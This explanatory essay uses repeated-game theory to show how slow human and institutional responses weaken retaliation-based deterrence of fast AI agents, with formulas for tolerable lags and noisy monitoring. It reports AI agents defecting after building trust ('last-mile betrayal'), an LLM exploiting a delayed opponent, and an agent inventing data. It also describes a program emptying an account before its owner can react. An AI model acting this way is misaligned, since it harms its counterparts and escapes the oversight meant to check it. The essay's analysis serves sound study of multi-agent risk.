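# How mismatched decision speeds between machines and humans weaken trust based on retaliation

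## How the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation

Two parties can cooperate without a contract, a court or any liking for each other if each can punish the other for cheating. A trader honours a verbal deal because a cheated partner would stop trading with them. A state keeps to an arms limit partly because its rival could answer a breach with one of its own. Game theorists have studied this kind of trust since about 1950, and their main finding is that it holds only if a cheater stands to lose more later than they gain now.

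Late punishment deters less because the cheater keeps profiting in the meantime and may gain enough to outweigh the punishment. This problem is worse when software makes the decisions on one side and people make them on the other, because the software can break an agreement and take its profit before the people notice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess and betray the other.

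Each player chooses to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below, from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), are those of the player choosing the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | x | y |

Here x is between 10 and 20, and y is between 0 and 10. Cheating is the better reply to a cooperator because x is more than 10, and the better reply to a cheat because y is more than 0. Two cheats still do worse than two cooperators because y is less than 10. If x were more than 20, the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

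Suppose x is 14 and y is 4. A player who cheats gets 14 instead of 10 if the other cooperates, and 4 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So two players who each reason correctly will both cheat and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

### Repetition and the trigger strategy

The incentives change in a repeated game, where the same two players expect to face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. One simple way to react is a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other player cheats and then punishing them. In the harshest version, the punishment is to cheat in every later round. Against a player who uses this version, a cheater gains 4 once but loses 6 in every later round, getting 4 instead of 10.

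Whether the later losses are big enough depends on how much the player cares about them. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, and it includes the chance that there will be no next round. Cooperating for ever is then worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Cheating now and taking the punishment is worth x + yδ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

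δ ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y).

With x at 14 and y at 4, the threshold is 0.4, so cooperation could last even if the relationship had a 60% chance of ending after each round. With x at 18 and y at 8, the hardest of the four versions Friedman and Oprea tested in the laboratory, the threshold is 0.8. The cutoff is abrupt. In one version of the dilemma in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), permanent cheating is the only stable outcome when δ is below 0.5, but steady cooperation also becomes possible at exactly 0.5.

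All this assumes that the injured player reacts in the next round. A slower reaction lets the cheater collect x for longer, so for any given payoffs, the threat deters cheating only up to some maximum delay.

The injured party must also be willing to carry out the threat. As Fudenberg and Maskin put it, punishing must be in the punishers' own interest. The trigger strategy easily meets this condition, because cheating is each player's best reply once they expect the other to cheat. Punishments that hurt the punisher are harder to sustain, and in the theory they require a further threat against anyone who fails to punish.

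The folk theorem holds that when players care enough about the future, fear of retaliation can sustain any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. Steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but two players who always cheat each other are also in equilibrium, so retaliation makes cooperation possible without making it certain. Outsiders may not welcome the cooperation, either. Friedman and Oprea describe a computerised fare system that let airlines in the 1990s change prices quickly and watch their rivals do the same. The US Justice Department believed the airlines used it to keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

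In theory, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain cooperation when both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason that far, and Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not. Some language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave in a broadly similar way. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which one player's chosen quantity was raised to 5.625 in round six to stage a betrayal. The opposing model retaliated with 5, then returned to 3.75 when the offender cut its quantity to 2.5 in round seven. The opposing model's cooperation also faded as the end of the game approached. This was a single staged test, but it suggests that the theory partly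 applies to language models.

### The four steps between a breach and its punishment

In the textbook repeated game, the players see every move, know who made it and respond in the next round. In practice, the injured party has to notice the breach, find out who committed it (attribution), decide how to respond, and carry out the response. The response lag, τ, covers all four steps. It runs from the breach, which may go undiscovered for a long time, until the retaliation begins to hurt the cheater.

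Speeding up one step may therefore achieve very little. Suppose a program flags a false invoice within ten milliseconds, but tracing the sender takes three days and a manager needs another week to close the account. The total lag is about ten days, and making the program a thousand times faster would not noticeably shorten it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes problems at several of these steps. It covers AI agents, which are language models that software allows to plan and act in a loop, and particularly those that deal with other organisations' agents. Such agents can act faster than human reviewers can read, so breaches may go unnoticed. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and if nobody can join them together, attribution fails. Once a transaction has crossed from one organisation to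 another, the first cannot reverse it alone and has to rely on goodwill, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which work "at human or legal speed".

Reid and colleagues also warn of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and then defects when the stakes are highest. In the payoff table's terms, the agent waits for a round in which x is unusually large. If it can then return under a new name, its δ for the old relationship is close to zero, so the threat of losing that relationship does little to deter it, however quickly the victim reacts.

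### Punishment and denial

Everything so far concerns deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A shop uses punishment when it prosecutes thieves and denial when it keeps its watches in a locked case.

Punishment comes after the breach, so any delay in responding favours the cheater. A locked case in a shop works at the moment of the attempted theft, and nobody has to identify the culprit first. But honest customers also have to wait for the key at every sale, whereas a threat that works takes little effort because nobody has to carry it out.

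Some of the safeguards that Reid and colleagues list are clearly either denial or punishment. Requiring a person to approve any irreversible or high-value deal is denial. A shared record of each agent's past conduct is punishment, since an agent that cheats loses later business. A cancellation window is harder to classify. It lets the victim take back the gain after the event, but only if the victim notices before the window closes, so it still depends on the lag. The window delays the moment when the gain becomes secure, which may be easier for a slow party to change than its own speed.

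### A scale of reaction times

Ordinary code is among the fastest decision systems. Trading programs react in microseconds to milliseconds, and online advertising exchanges complete their auctions in milliseconds, as Reid and colleagues note.

Language models are far slower. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) timed eight of them in a Minecraft game that kept running while they processed each turn. GPT-5.6 Terra was the quickest, with a median of 2.4 seconds between an observation and a finished turn, and Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds. At these speeds, Terra completed a median of 13 turns per game and Grok 4.6 completed four. Extra reasoning can add much longer delays. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. The slightly stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 40 seconds, which the experimenters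 judged impractical because a whole turn lasted 60. These times cover only deciding and acting. In a real dispute, the agent would first have to notice the breach and trace it.

Human operators can take from seconds to hours to respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the crew of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted its judgement, and it shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard. Delays grow when the situation is less urgent. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and four agents spent four days looking for it. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stepped in to end it. Most of that delay came after people had noticed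 the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist.

Courts and governments typically take months to years. The table compares these ranges with a language-model turn of five seconds, a round figure within the *Four Bridges* range.

| Who reacts | Usual time | Compared with a five-second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and auction programs | microseconds to milliseconds | 5,000 reactions per turn, at one millisecond each |
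| Language-model agents | seconds, sometimes most of a minute | one turn |
| Human operators | seconds to hours | 12 turns in a minute, 5,760 in eight hours |
| Courts and governments | months to years | about 6.3 million turns in a year |

A language model is slow compared with ordinary code but very fast compared with an institution. Its slowness may not limit it for long, because an agent that can write and run a program can hand tasks that need speed to the program.

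### Speed as a danger among AI agents

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Hammond and colleagues on what could go wrong when many AI systems interact. Two of the report's seven risk factors are relevant to the worry about speed.

Hammond and colleagues discuss speed under "destabilising dynamics", which concerns feedback loops among systems that keep adapting to one another. Their leading example is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. They argue that competition pushes firms towards trading agents that act much faster than their human overseers, who then struggle to react when something goes wrong. They expect more such episodes as fast agents spread, and suggest an enforced pause as one remedy.

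An owner can run an agent from a distance and create or delete it at will, so others have little reason to rely on it. One answer is a credible commitment, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or very damaging to whoever breaks it. But an arrangement that makes promises believable also makes threats believable, including an extortionist's. Some commitments may also be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. A party that automates its retaliation, whether to make it certain or just fast, gives up the chance to catch a mistake.

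The two discussions by Hammond and colleagues contain the premises for an argument they don't make themselves, that a fast agent could cheat a slow party and escape the consequences. If people react too late to stop a crash, they may also react too late to punish a breach, which would weaken trust that rests on punishment. The unique agent identifiers that the report recommends as a basis for reputation would help shorten one part of the lag, the time it takes to attribute a breach.

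Later writers have mostly focused on the loss of oversight. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic brakes that would slow particular agents, or pause nearly all of them, when transactions between agents suddenly speed up. Both papers deal more with preventing accidents than with policing cheats. Reid and colleagues come closer to the question of retaliation because they consider fast agents and slow recourse together.

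There is little evidence so far that speed alone decides who wins. In *Four Bridges*, one agent knows which of four rooms carries a penalty, and the other three have to guess or trust what they hear. When uninformed, the slowest model entered the penalty room in 39% of its games and the fastest in 33%, with no steady trend in between. But every vote in that game is final and the players have random aliases, so no player could have retaliated at any speed.

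*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested the effect of delayed retaliation. Two copies of a language model played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could switch between cooperating and cheating every second, but each switch took effect, and became visible to the opponent, only after a fixed delay. The prompt mentioned the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploitation. Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and one-sided exploitation took its place. One agent, playing with a 5-second delay, mistook its opponent's slow response for forgiveness. It wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and cheated again.

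At delays of 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered, which the simple theory would not predict. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to retaliation coming so late that feuds seldom started, and they reproduced the pattern with a simple model of players who mostly copy each other's last move. The personalities they wrote into the prompts probably also contributed, since these made the agents highly agreeable and quick to return to cooperation after cheating once. The experiment was small, with ten games at each delay, and both players always had the same delay, so it did not test what happens when a fast agent meets a slow one.

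## How late a response can come before the threat fails

We can use the threshold δ ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y) to calculate the longest response lag at which the threat still works, which depends mostly on how long the relationship is likely to last. The figures below come from the standard model with illustrative payoffs, so they show how the limit behaves but don't measure any real market or dispute.

### The limit in clock time

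If the payoffs are daily rates, two cooperating parties earn 10 a day each, and a party that cheats a cooperator earns x a day. The value of earnings that arrive after t days is multiplied by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. Like δ, r includes the chance that the relationship ends. If that chance is the only reason to discount, r = 0.1 per day means the relationship will last ten more days on average.

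Cooperating for ever is worth 10/r. A cheater earns x until the response arrives at time τ and y from then on, which is worth

[x(1 − e^(−rτ)) + y e^(−rτ)]/r.

Cooperation pays at least as well when e^(−rτ) ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y). Solving for the lag gives

τ ≤ (1/r) ln[(x − y)/(x − 10)],

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If x is 14, y is 4 and r is 0.1 per day, the limit is ten times the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 9.2 days. If x is 18 and y is 8, with the same r, the limit is ten times the natural logarithm of 1.25, or about 2.2 days. Punishing the false invoice described earlier took about ten days, which is longer than both limits.

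The table gives the limit for each of the four payoff pairs that Friedman and Oprea used in the lab. The last column is in moves, as explained below.

| x | y | Longest lag at r = 0.1 per day | Most unanswered moves at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 9.2 days | 915 |
| 18 | 4 | 5.6 days | 559 |
| 14 | 8 | 4.1 days | 405 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.2 days | 223 |

Raising y from 4 to 8 makes the punishment milder, and raising x from 14 to 18 makes the temptation bigger. In these examples, the milder punishment shortens the limit on how late a response can come by more than the bigger temptation does.

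The limit is proportional to 1/r, so if r were 0.1 per year, the 9.2 days would become 9.2 years. Whether a ten-day response is too slow therefore depends on the relationship's expected remaining life. The longest tolerable lag ranges from 92% of that time in the easiest case to 22% in the hardest.

These limits assume the harshest punishment, in which cooperation never resumes. If the victim instead punishes for ten days and then forgives, the cheater loses 10 − y a day for only those ten days. The limits then fall from 9.2 days to 6.7 and from 2.2 days to 1.5, so the victim has to respond sooner.

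### Counting in moves

Some relationships are easier to count in moves than in days. Let K be the number of further moves the cheater makes before the victim learns of the breach, so that K = 0 is the textbook case. The cheater collects x on K + 1 moves, and cooperation holds if

δ^(K+1) ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y).

If δ = 0.999, which could mean that each move has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the threat fails once the cheater can make more than 915 unanswered moves when x is 14 and y is 4, or more than 223 when x is 18 and y is 8. Two programs making 100 moves a second would reach these limits in about 9 seconds and 2 seconds, so a human supervisor who needs a minute to react would be far too late.

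Losing 0.1% per move at 100 moves a second amounts to losing about 10% per second, so the earlier figures apply with seconds in place of days. In effect, the relationship now lasts ten seconds on average instead of ten days.

But faster play does not always shorten a relationship. Suppose the same two programs work under a supply agreement that the owners might end on any day, with r still at 0.1 per day. The limit is again 9.2 days, and the cheater could make about 79 million unanswered moves in that time without making cheating worthwhile. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether the relationship's end is determined by elapsed time or by the number of moves. An agreement to complete a thousand transactions, for example, ends after a set number of moves, so faster software finishes it sooner.

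### Waiting on purpose

So far we have assumed a fixed lag that everybody knows. In practice one player may hear of a breach at once and another much later, and neither may know what the other has heard. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) showed in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that patient players can still cooperate in this situation, as long as they know the longest possible lag.

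The method divides the game into interleaved threads. Suppose news of any move arrives within two further moves, so K = 2. Moves 0, 3, 6 and so on form one thread, moves 1, 4, 7 another, and moves 2, 5, 8 a third. At move 3, a player considers only move 0, which everybody has heard about by then, and ignores anything it already knows about moves 1 and 2. The same holds at every later move, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game with no lag.

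With a lag of K moves, the next move in a thread is K + 1 moves away, so the thread's discount factor is δ^(K+1) instead of δ. A pattern of play that is stable without lags whenever δ exceeds some threshold is stable with lags whenever δ^(K+1) exceeds the same threshold. With x at 14 and y at 4, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.4 with no lag to about 0.91 with a lag of nine moves and 0.99 with a lag of 99. With x at 18 and y at 8, it rises from 0.8 to about 0.98 and 0.998 for the same lags.

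This condition is the same as for a plain trigger strategy, although the punishment looks much milder. A player who cheats once in one thread gains once and then suffers on every third move. Against a plain trigger strategy, the cheater gains three times in a row and then suffers on every move. Gain and loss shrink in the same proportion, so the limit does not change.

A victim who hears early deliberately waits to punish, and so goes on cooperating with a known cheat for a few more moves. With several players, the wait prevents those who have not yet heard about the original cheating from mistaking the punisher for a new cheat. It also requires each report to show which move it concerns. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of distant friends who exchange gifts by post and can read the postmarks.

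The result concerns whether players who care enough about the future can cooperate when the longest lag, K, is fixed. It doesn't carry over directly to faster software, which raises both K and δ. If moves come ten times as often, each move is discounted less, so δ gets closer to 1, but a response that takes three days now arrives ten times as many moves later. The two effects cancel, so δ^(K+1) stays close to e^(−rτ), and faster players are no easier to deter even though they are more patient per move.

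Fudenberg and colleagues expect their results to hold if long lags become somewhat more likely as players become more patient, but they do not know how quickly that likelihood can rise before the results fail. For the simple trigger strategy with a fixed lag, the formula above gives a tolerable number of unanswered moves that grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so halving the discount per move, 1 − δ, roughly doubles it.

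Nishimoto and colleagues object that the threads proof shows that cooperation is possible but not what delays do in practice. That seems right, since players don't have to use the strategy in the proof.

### News that comes very late or never

Threads need an upper limit on the lag. If delays can be arbitrarily long, no spacing between a thread's moves can guarantee that news of one move arrives before the next.

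For two players, Fudenberg and colleagues handle late reports by spacing the threads so widely that few reports miss their turn, and by ignoring those that do. They design the strategies so that, at regular intervals, a player's best move stops depending on anything that happened before, so nobody has a reason to act on a report of earlier events that arrives after that point. The method works even if delays are common and long, but it requires that reports are nearly always accurate and that few are lost altogether. For patient players, losing evidence is therefore a bigger problem than getting it late.

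Spacing the threads widely still raises the δ that cooperation requires. Suppose that news of a breach has a 1% chance of arriving at each move. The news takes about 100 moves on average, but the players would have to space the threads about 460 moves apart to be 99% sure of having it in time. With x at 14 and y at 4, δ would then have to be at least 0.998, compared with 0.991 for a steady lag of 99 moves. The average lag can be a poor guide to the required δ because the spacing has to allow for rare, long delays.

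With more players and noisy evidence, Fudenberg and colleagues let the players tell each other what they have seen. If the reports conflict, or if nobody reports anything, cooperation ends for good. A player who has seen nothing therefore has a reason to invent a report, in case everyone else stays silent too. That reason disappears only if the player can be fairly sure that someone else has seen the evidence. The messages must also arrive immediately or within a known time. Fudenberg and colleagues also leave open whether cooperation could survive if messages had no maximum delay.

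Another difficulty is that circumstances can change while the victim waits. *Games with Delays* (Berwanger and van den Bogaard, 2015) extends the threads idea to games that move between situations, or "states". A thread can continue only when its news has arrived and the game is back in the state where the thread left off. The paper's procedure keeps a separate thread for each state, plus one to start with, and picks whichever is ready.

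If a supplier cheats during a shortage and the next shortage is years away, the buyer may not be able to retaliate until then. By that time, the punishment could count for almost nothing to a supplier who discounts the future. Because the wait can have no upper limit, Berwanger and van den Bogaard find it hard to guarantee anything for players who discount. Their result instead covers payoffs measured by long-run averages and similar criteria, which weigh a late punishment as much as an early one, so it offers little assurance that a delayed response will deter an impatient supplier.

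### One quick witness among several

A group can tolerate slow members if someone in it is quick. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, studied players who always learn correctly what the others did, but with delays that vary from pair to pair. Even within a pair, one player may see the other's moves sooner.

In his main example, three players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all cheat. A player who cheats alone earns 4, and if exactly two cheat, they earn 2 each. Anyone who cooperates while another player cheats earns nothing.

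Players 1 and 3 see each other's moves one round late, but there is no delay between either of them and player 2. If player 1 cheats, player 2 retaliates in the next round and player 3 in the round after. Player 1 therefore earns 4, then 2, then 1 in every later round. Without delays, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. The one-round delay raises this minimum to about 0.414 for players 1 and 3.

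Longer delays further raise the minimum discount factor at which the threat deters defection, but never above 1/2, provided that at least one other player sees each player's moves at once. In a two-player game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, only the victim can retaliate. The minimum without a lag is again 1/3, but it rises to 0.58 with a lag of one round and 0.99 with a lag of 99, and it approaches 1 as the lag grows.

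The difference comes from the size of the quick witness's retaliation. It immediately cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, and the slow players only add to that punishment later. If the witness could cut the payoff only to 3.5, cheating would still yield more than cooperating until the others joined in, and their long delay would matter again. So a fast monitor helps most when it can make cheating worse than cooperating by itself. If it can only raise an alarm, the punishment still has to wait for whoever can act.

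Kinateder uses a slower scheme for games in general. Everyone keeps to the agreement until the whole group knows about the breach. The group then punishes the offender together and afterwards rewards the punishers. Players who are patient enough can sustain the same outcomes as they could without delays, but less patient players may lose some of them.

### Relationships with a fixed length

*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes how cooperation can survive in a game of fixed length if the players don't know how close the end is.

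In one hypothetical example, two security companies each run a program on every server in a network. At each server, the two programs can share information about threats or withhold it. Withholding saves effort and amounts to cheating. The servers become active one at a time, in random order, and only once each. A program can detect which alarms have reached it but not whether its server comes early or late in the order. If one company's program withholds information, the other's sends an alarm through the network, and every program that receives the alarm stops sharing.

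Let n be the number of servers and let τ, counted in rounds for the moment, be the longest time an alarm can take to cross the network. The cheater gets at most τ + 1 unanswered moves. In the payoffs used here, the companies can sustain cooperation everywhere if

x ≤ 10 + (10 − y)(n − τ)(n − τ − 1)/[(2n − τ)(τ + 1)].

With 100 servers, the condition allows alarms to take up to 35 rounds when x is 14 and y is 4, but only nine when x is 18 and y is 8. If alarms take 99 rounds or more, the condition fails however small the temptation, because the game may end before they arrive.

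For large networks, the formula simplifies to a rule that the square of the share of the game remaining after the lag must be at least (x − 10)/(x − y). The lag can take up to about 37% of the game in the easier case and 11% in the harder one. As in the clock-time model, a longer relationship can tolerate a longer lag. Mordo and colleagues assume that every alarm takes the longest possible time, so a real network might tolerate a somewhat longer lag. They also point out that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, the longest delay grows more slowly than the number of servers, which makes cooperation easier as the network expands.

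If the players know when the game ends, a short lag can still help, but the reason is less strict. Friedman and Oprea, adapting an argument by the economist Roy Radner, consider a player who stops cooperating only if the other cheats. Compared with the ideal of cheating just before the other does, this player loses at most (x + y − 10)τ, where τ is now the lag as a share of the whole period. With a lag of 1%, that is 0.08 points out of about 10 when x is 14 and y is 4, and 0.16 when x is 18 and y is 8. With a lag of an eighth of the period, the losses are one point and two. Players who ignore very small losses may therefore cooperate almost to the end if responses are fast, although strictly rational players would still cheat from the start.

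The same arithmetic can be applied to the 60-second games that Nishimoto and colleagues ran between language models. The payoffs were 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for cooperating together, 1 for cheating together and 0 for being cheated. Against permanent retaliation, cheating would raise a player's total only when the time left was less than about twice the retaliation delay. That means the last 10 seconds with a 5-second delay, and the last 40 with a 20-second delay.

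The experimenters measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds, so some of the drop at moderate delays could be ordinary end-of-game cheating, if the models had information about when the game would end. But the incentive to cheat was strongest at the longest delay, where cooperation partly recovered, so the models can't have been following that incentive closely. The models' record of the game also covered only the past 15 seconds. At a 20-second delay, the breach would have dropped out of the record before the retaliation arrived, which could make the punishment look unprovoked.

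### When speed changes the limit

Faster machines don't necessarily make retaliation too slow. Suppose two firms' trading programs start dealing with each other a thousand times a day instead of once, with each deal worth as much as before. The cheater's gain and the loss from ending the relationship both grow a thousandfold. The ratio (x − y)/(x − 10) doesn't change, so with r still at 0.1 per day, the limit stays at 9.2 days or 2.2 days.

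It does change if speed adds more to the gains from cheating than to the gains from cooperating. This might happen when one seller can change its prices many times before a rival can change its own once. The ratio is equal to 1 + (10 − y)/(x − 10), so the limit shrinks as the cheater's extra gain, x − 10, grows. With y at 4 and r at 0.1 per day, an extra gain of 4 a day allows the 9.2-day lag. An extra gain of 40 allows 1.4 days, and 400 allows about three and a half hours. (Gains this large go beyond the usual limit of 20 on x, so taking turns exploiting each other would pay even better, but the condition for steady cooperation is the same.)

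A cheater who can leave before the response arrives is also harder to deter. After the lag, it earns whatever it can elsewhere, and that income replaces y in the formula. With x at 14 and an outside income of 9 a day, the limit falls from 9.2 days to 2.2. If the outside income is 10, the limit is zero, because the cheater loses nothing by ending the relationship. Speed helps a cheater if it can close one account and open another within the lag, while a cheater that needs months to build up new business has more to lose.

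Finally, the cheater may be after a single prize, such as the money in an account or a copy of a secret file. Call its value S, and suppose the cheater can take all of it before the victim responds. Until then, the victim suspects nothing and the cheater goes on earning 10 a day. After the lag it earns y. Cheating is therefore worth S plus 10(1 − e^(−rτ))/r plus y e^(−rτ)/r, compared with 10/r for staying honest, and the threat works only if

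S ≤ e^(−rτ)(10 − y)/r.

The table shows the largest prize the threat can protect at r = 0.1 per day. A value of 60 equals the earnings from six days of cooperation.

| Response lag | Largest safe prize, y = 4 | Largest safe prize, y = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 |
| 1 day | 54 | 18 |
| 7 days | 30 | 10 |
| 30 days | 3 | 1 |

Cutting the lag from 30 days to one greatly increases what the threat can protect, but cutting it from one day to nothing adds only about a tenth. Even an instant response wouldn't deter a theft of 100 in either column, because the relationship isn't worth that much to the thief. A busier relationship would be, since the threat could protect ten times as much if honest dealings grew tenfold while the prize stayed the same.

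Speed matters because it determines how much a cheater can take before the victim responds. Suppose a program has access to an account holding 100, y is 4 and the owner needs three days to respond. The threat of retaliation can protect only about 44, so a program that can empty the account in a second has an incentive to do so. If the bank limits payments to 5 a day, the program can take only 15 before the owner acts, and the threat works again even though the owner is no faster. The limit also slows honest users, since a legitimate payment of 100 would now take 20 days.

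## Noisy evidence and the cost of reacting too soon

The limits on delay described so far assume that news of a breach is almost always true, but the evidence is often weaker than that. A supplier whose deliveries run late may be neglecting the contract or just having a bad week, and a company under cyberattack may blame the wrong attacker. Anyone who retaliates at once will sometimes punish an honest partner. Waiting allows time to gather more evidence, so a slow response can support more cooperation than a fast one.

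The benefit of waiting depends on how noisy the evidence is. In *Dynamic Games with Information Lag*, Bhaskar and Obara (2010) found that late information often makes long relationships more efficient when monitoring is imperfect, but never when it is perfect.

### More patience, shorter moves or faster reports

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce worked out the reason in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). In their model, two partners each see only a noisy signal of what the other has done. They distinguish three changes that are easy to confuse: a lower interest rate (the discount rate r), a shorter period during which each partner's action stays fixed, and a shorter wait before the partners see the accumulated information.

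Under perfect monitoring, the three changes are equivalent because, for given payoffs, whether the threat works depends only on the product of the interest rate r and the lag τ. Halving r therefore helps as much as halving τ.

The equivalence no longer holds when evidence is noisy. A lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but once the rate is low, shorter moves and faster reports both make cooperation harder because each decision to punish rests on less evidence.

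### What honest partners pay

Let p be the chance that a review produces a bad signal when both partners cooperate, and q the chance when one of them cheats. The ratio L = q/p is how many times more likely a bad signal is when one partner cheats. The gain from cheating is g, which equals x − 10 in the payoffs used here.

Suppose each bad signal sets off a punishment that costs each partner P, in the same units as one move's payoff. A cooperator then loses pP per move on average, and a cheater loses qP. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the difference, (q − p)P, is at least g, so the mildest punishment that works is P = g/(q − p). Honest partners suffer it too when they are unlucky. It costs them pg/(q − p) per move, which is the same as g/(L − 1). Hence

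best symmetric payoff = 10 − g/(L − 1).

"Symmetric" means the partners suffer together, as they do when a bad signal sets off a period of mutual cheating. The discount rate doesn't appear in the formula. Patience makes a large enough punishment possible, but it doesn't reduce how much honest partners lose because the evidence is weak. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) derives the same expression for a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones.

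In one example, two partners run a sales business. Sales arrive at random, averaging three a day if both partners work and one a day if either shirks. The bad signal is a review period with no sales, and for now neither partner can change their behaviour between reviews. If a review covers d days, then L, the probability of the bad signal when a partner shirks divided by its probability when both work, is e^(2d).

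| Time between reviews | Chance of no sale, both cooperate | Chance of no sale, one cheats | L | Loss to honest partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 96% | 1.09 | 11.5g |
| 6 hours | 47% | 78% | 1.65 | 1.5g |
| 1 day | 5% | 37% | 7.4 | 0.16g |
| 2 days | 0.2% | 14% | 55 | 0.02g |

An hour without a sale is almost no evidence of cheating, since honest partners go most hours without one. With x at 14, g is 4 a day, and honest partners would lose 46 a day under hourly review. Cooperation brings in only 10 a day, so it is impossible however patient they are. Under daily review, they lose about 0.6 a day and keep 9.4.

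### Keeping the score hidden

If the partners can change their behaviour every hour but see the sales figures only once a day, a partner can shirk for a single hour. This brings in a twenty-fourth of the gain from shirking all day and makes an empty day only 9% more likely. Deterring it takes a heavier punishment, which raises the loss to honest partners from 0.16g to 0.48g. That is still one twenty-fourth of the loss with hourly reports, because one punishment after an empty day deters shirking in all 24 hours.

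The saving disappears if the partners can watch the sales come in. Someone who makes a sale at nine in the morning knows that the day has already passed the test and can shirk until midnight. As long as punishment hurts both sides, the formula with the hourly L limits every strategy based on the public record, including those that wait before reacting. So it isn't enough for the injured party to wait. The partner under review must also be unable to see the running score, which may be hard to arrange if that partner is a program with access to the same data.

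Lags in real reports vary. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) models a firm selling to a stream of customers who can't observe its effort, where news of each product's quality becomes public after a random delay. With no delay, the firm's best payoff falls short of full cooperation by g/(L − 1), as before. A fixed delay of one period halves that shortfall if the firm is very patient, and a fixed delay of N periods divides it by N + 1.

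If each report instead comes either immediately or two periods late, with equal chances, the average delay is still one period but the loss shrinks only by a factor of 1.75. The benefit depends on how long the firm waits for the first report about any of its products, and one report is likely to come early when delays vary. Obara and Bhaskar conclude that for a given average delay, more variable delays are worse, although their draft does not yet prove this formally. People also may not take advantage of late news. In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) found that delaying noisy information lowered cooperation in the laboratory.

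### Good events and bad events

Fast review does less harm when the signal is a bad event, such as a complaint, than when it is the absence of a good one. Suppose complaints arrive once a day on average when both partners cooperate and three times a day when one cheats. In a given hour, the chance of a complaint is about 4% under cooperation and 12% under cheating, so L is 2.9 and the loss is 0.53g. Reviewing every minute or every second brings L close to 3 and the loss close to 0.5g. An hour without a complaint is normal, so it triggers nothing, whereas in the sales example nearly every hour looked suspicious even when the partners were honest.

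Fudenberg and Levine's paper examines what happens with a wider range of signals when the time between moves shrinks to zero. Cooperation collapses completely if the signals are isolated good events. If they are isolated bad events, some cooperation can survive as long as the events are informative enough, but false alarms still leave honest players worse off.

Fudenberg and Levine also consider signals that add up many tiny events and so move continuously, as a market price does. If cheating shifts only the signal's average direction, cooperation collapses again. If cheating makes the signal more volatile, they find that very patient players can get close to full cooperation by punishing only the extreme swings that honest behaviour would hardly ever produce. If cheating makes the signal calmer, the result lies in between. They describe the case of exactly unchanged volatility as a knife-edge,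 because even a small effect on volatility changes the result.

Automatic retaliation is therefore much safer as a response to an alarm that seldom sounds by accident than as a response to disappointing results.

### Compensation instead of a feud

The loss of 11.5g arises because punishment hurts both partners, and it can be avoided if the offender pays the victim instead. Suppose one partner makes all the sales, so an empty hour can only be that partner's fault or bad luck, and g is again 4 a day. An hour of shirking gains the seller 0.17 and makes an empty hour about 7.7 percentage points more likely. A fee of 2.17, paid to the other partner for every empty hour, therefore cancels the expected gain from shirking.

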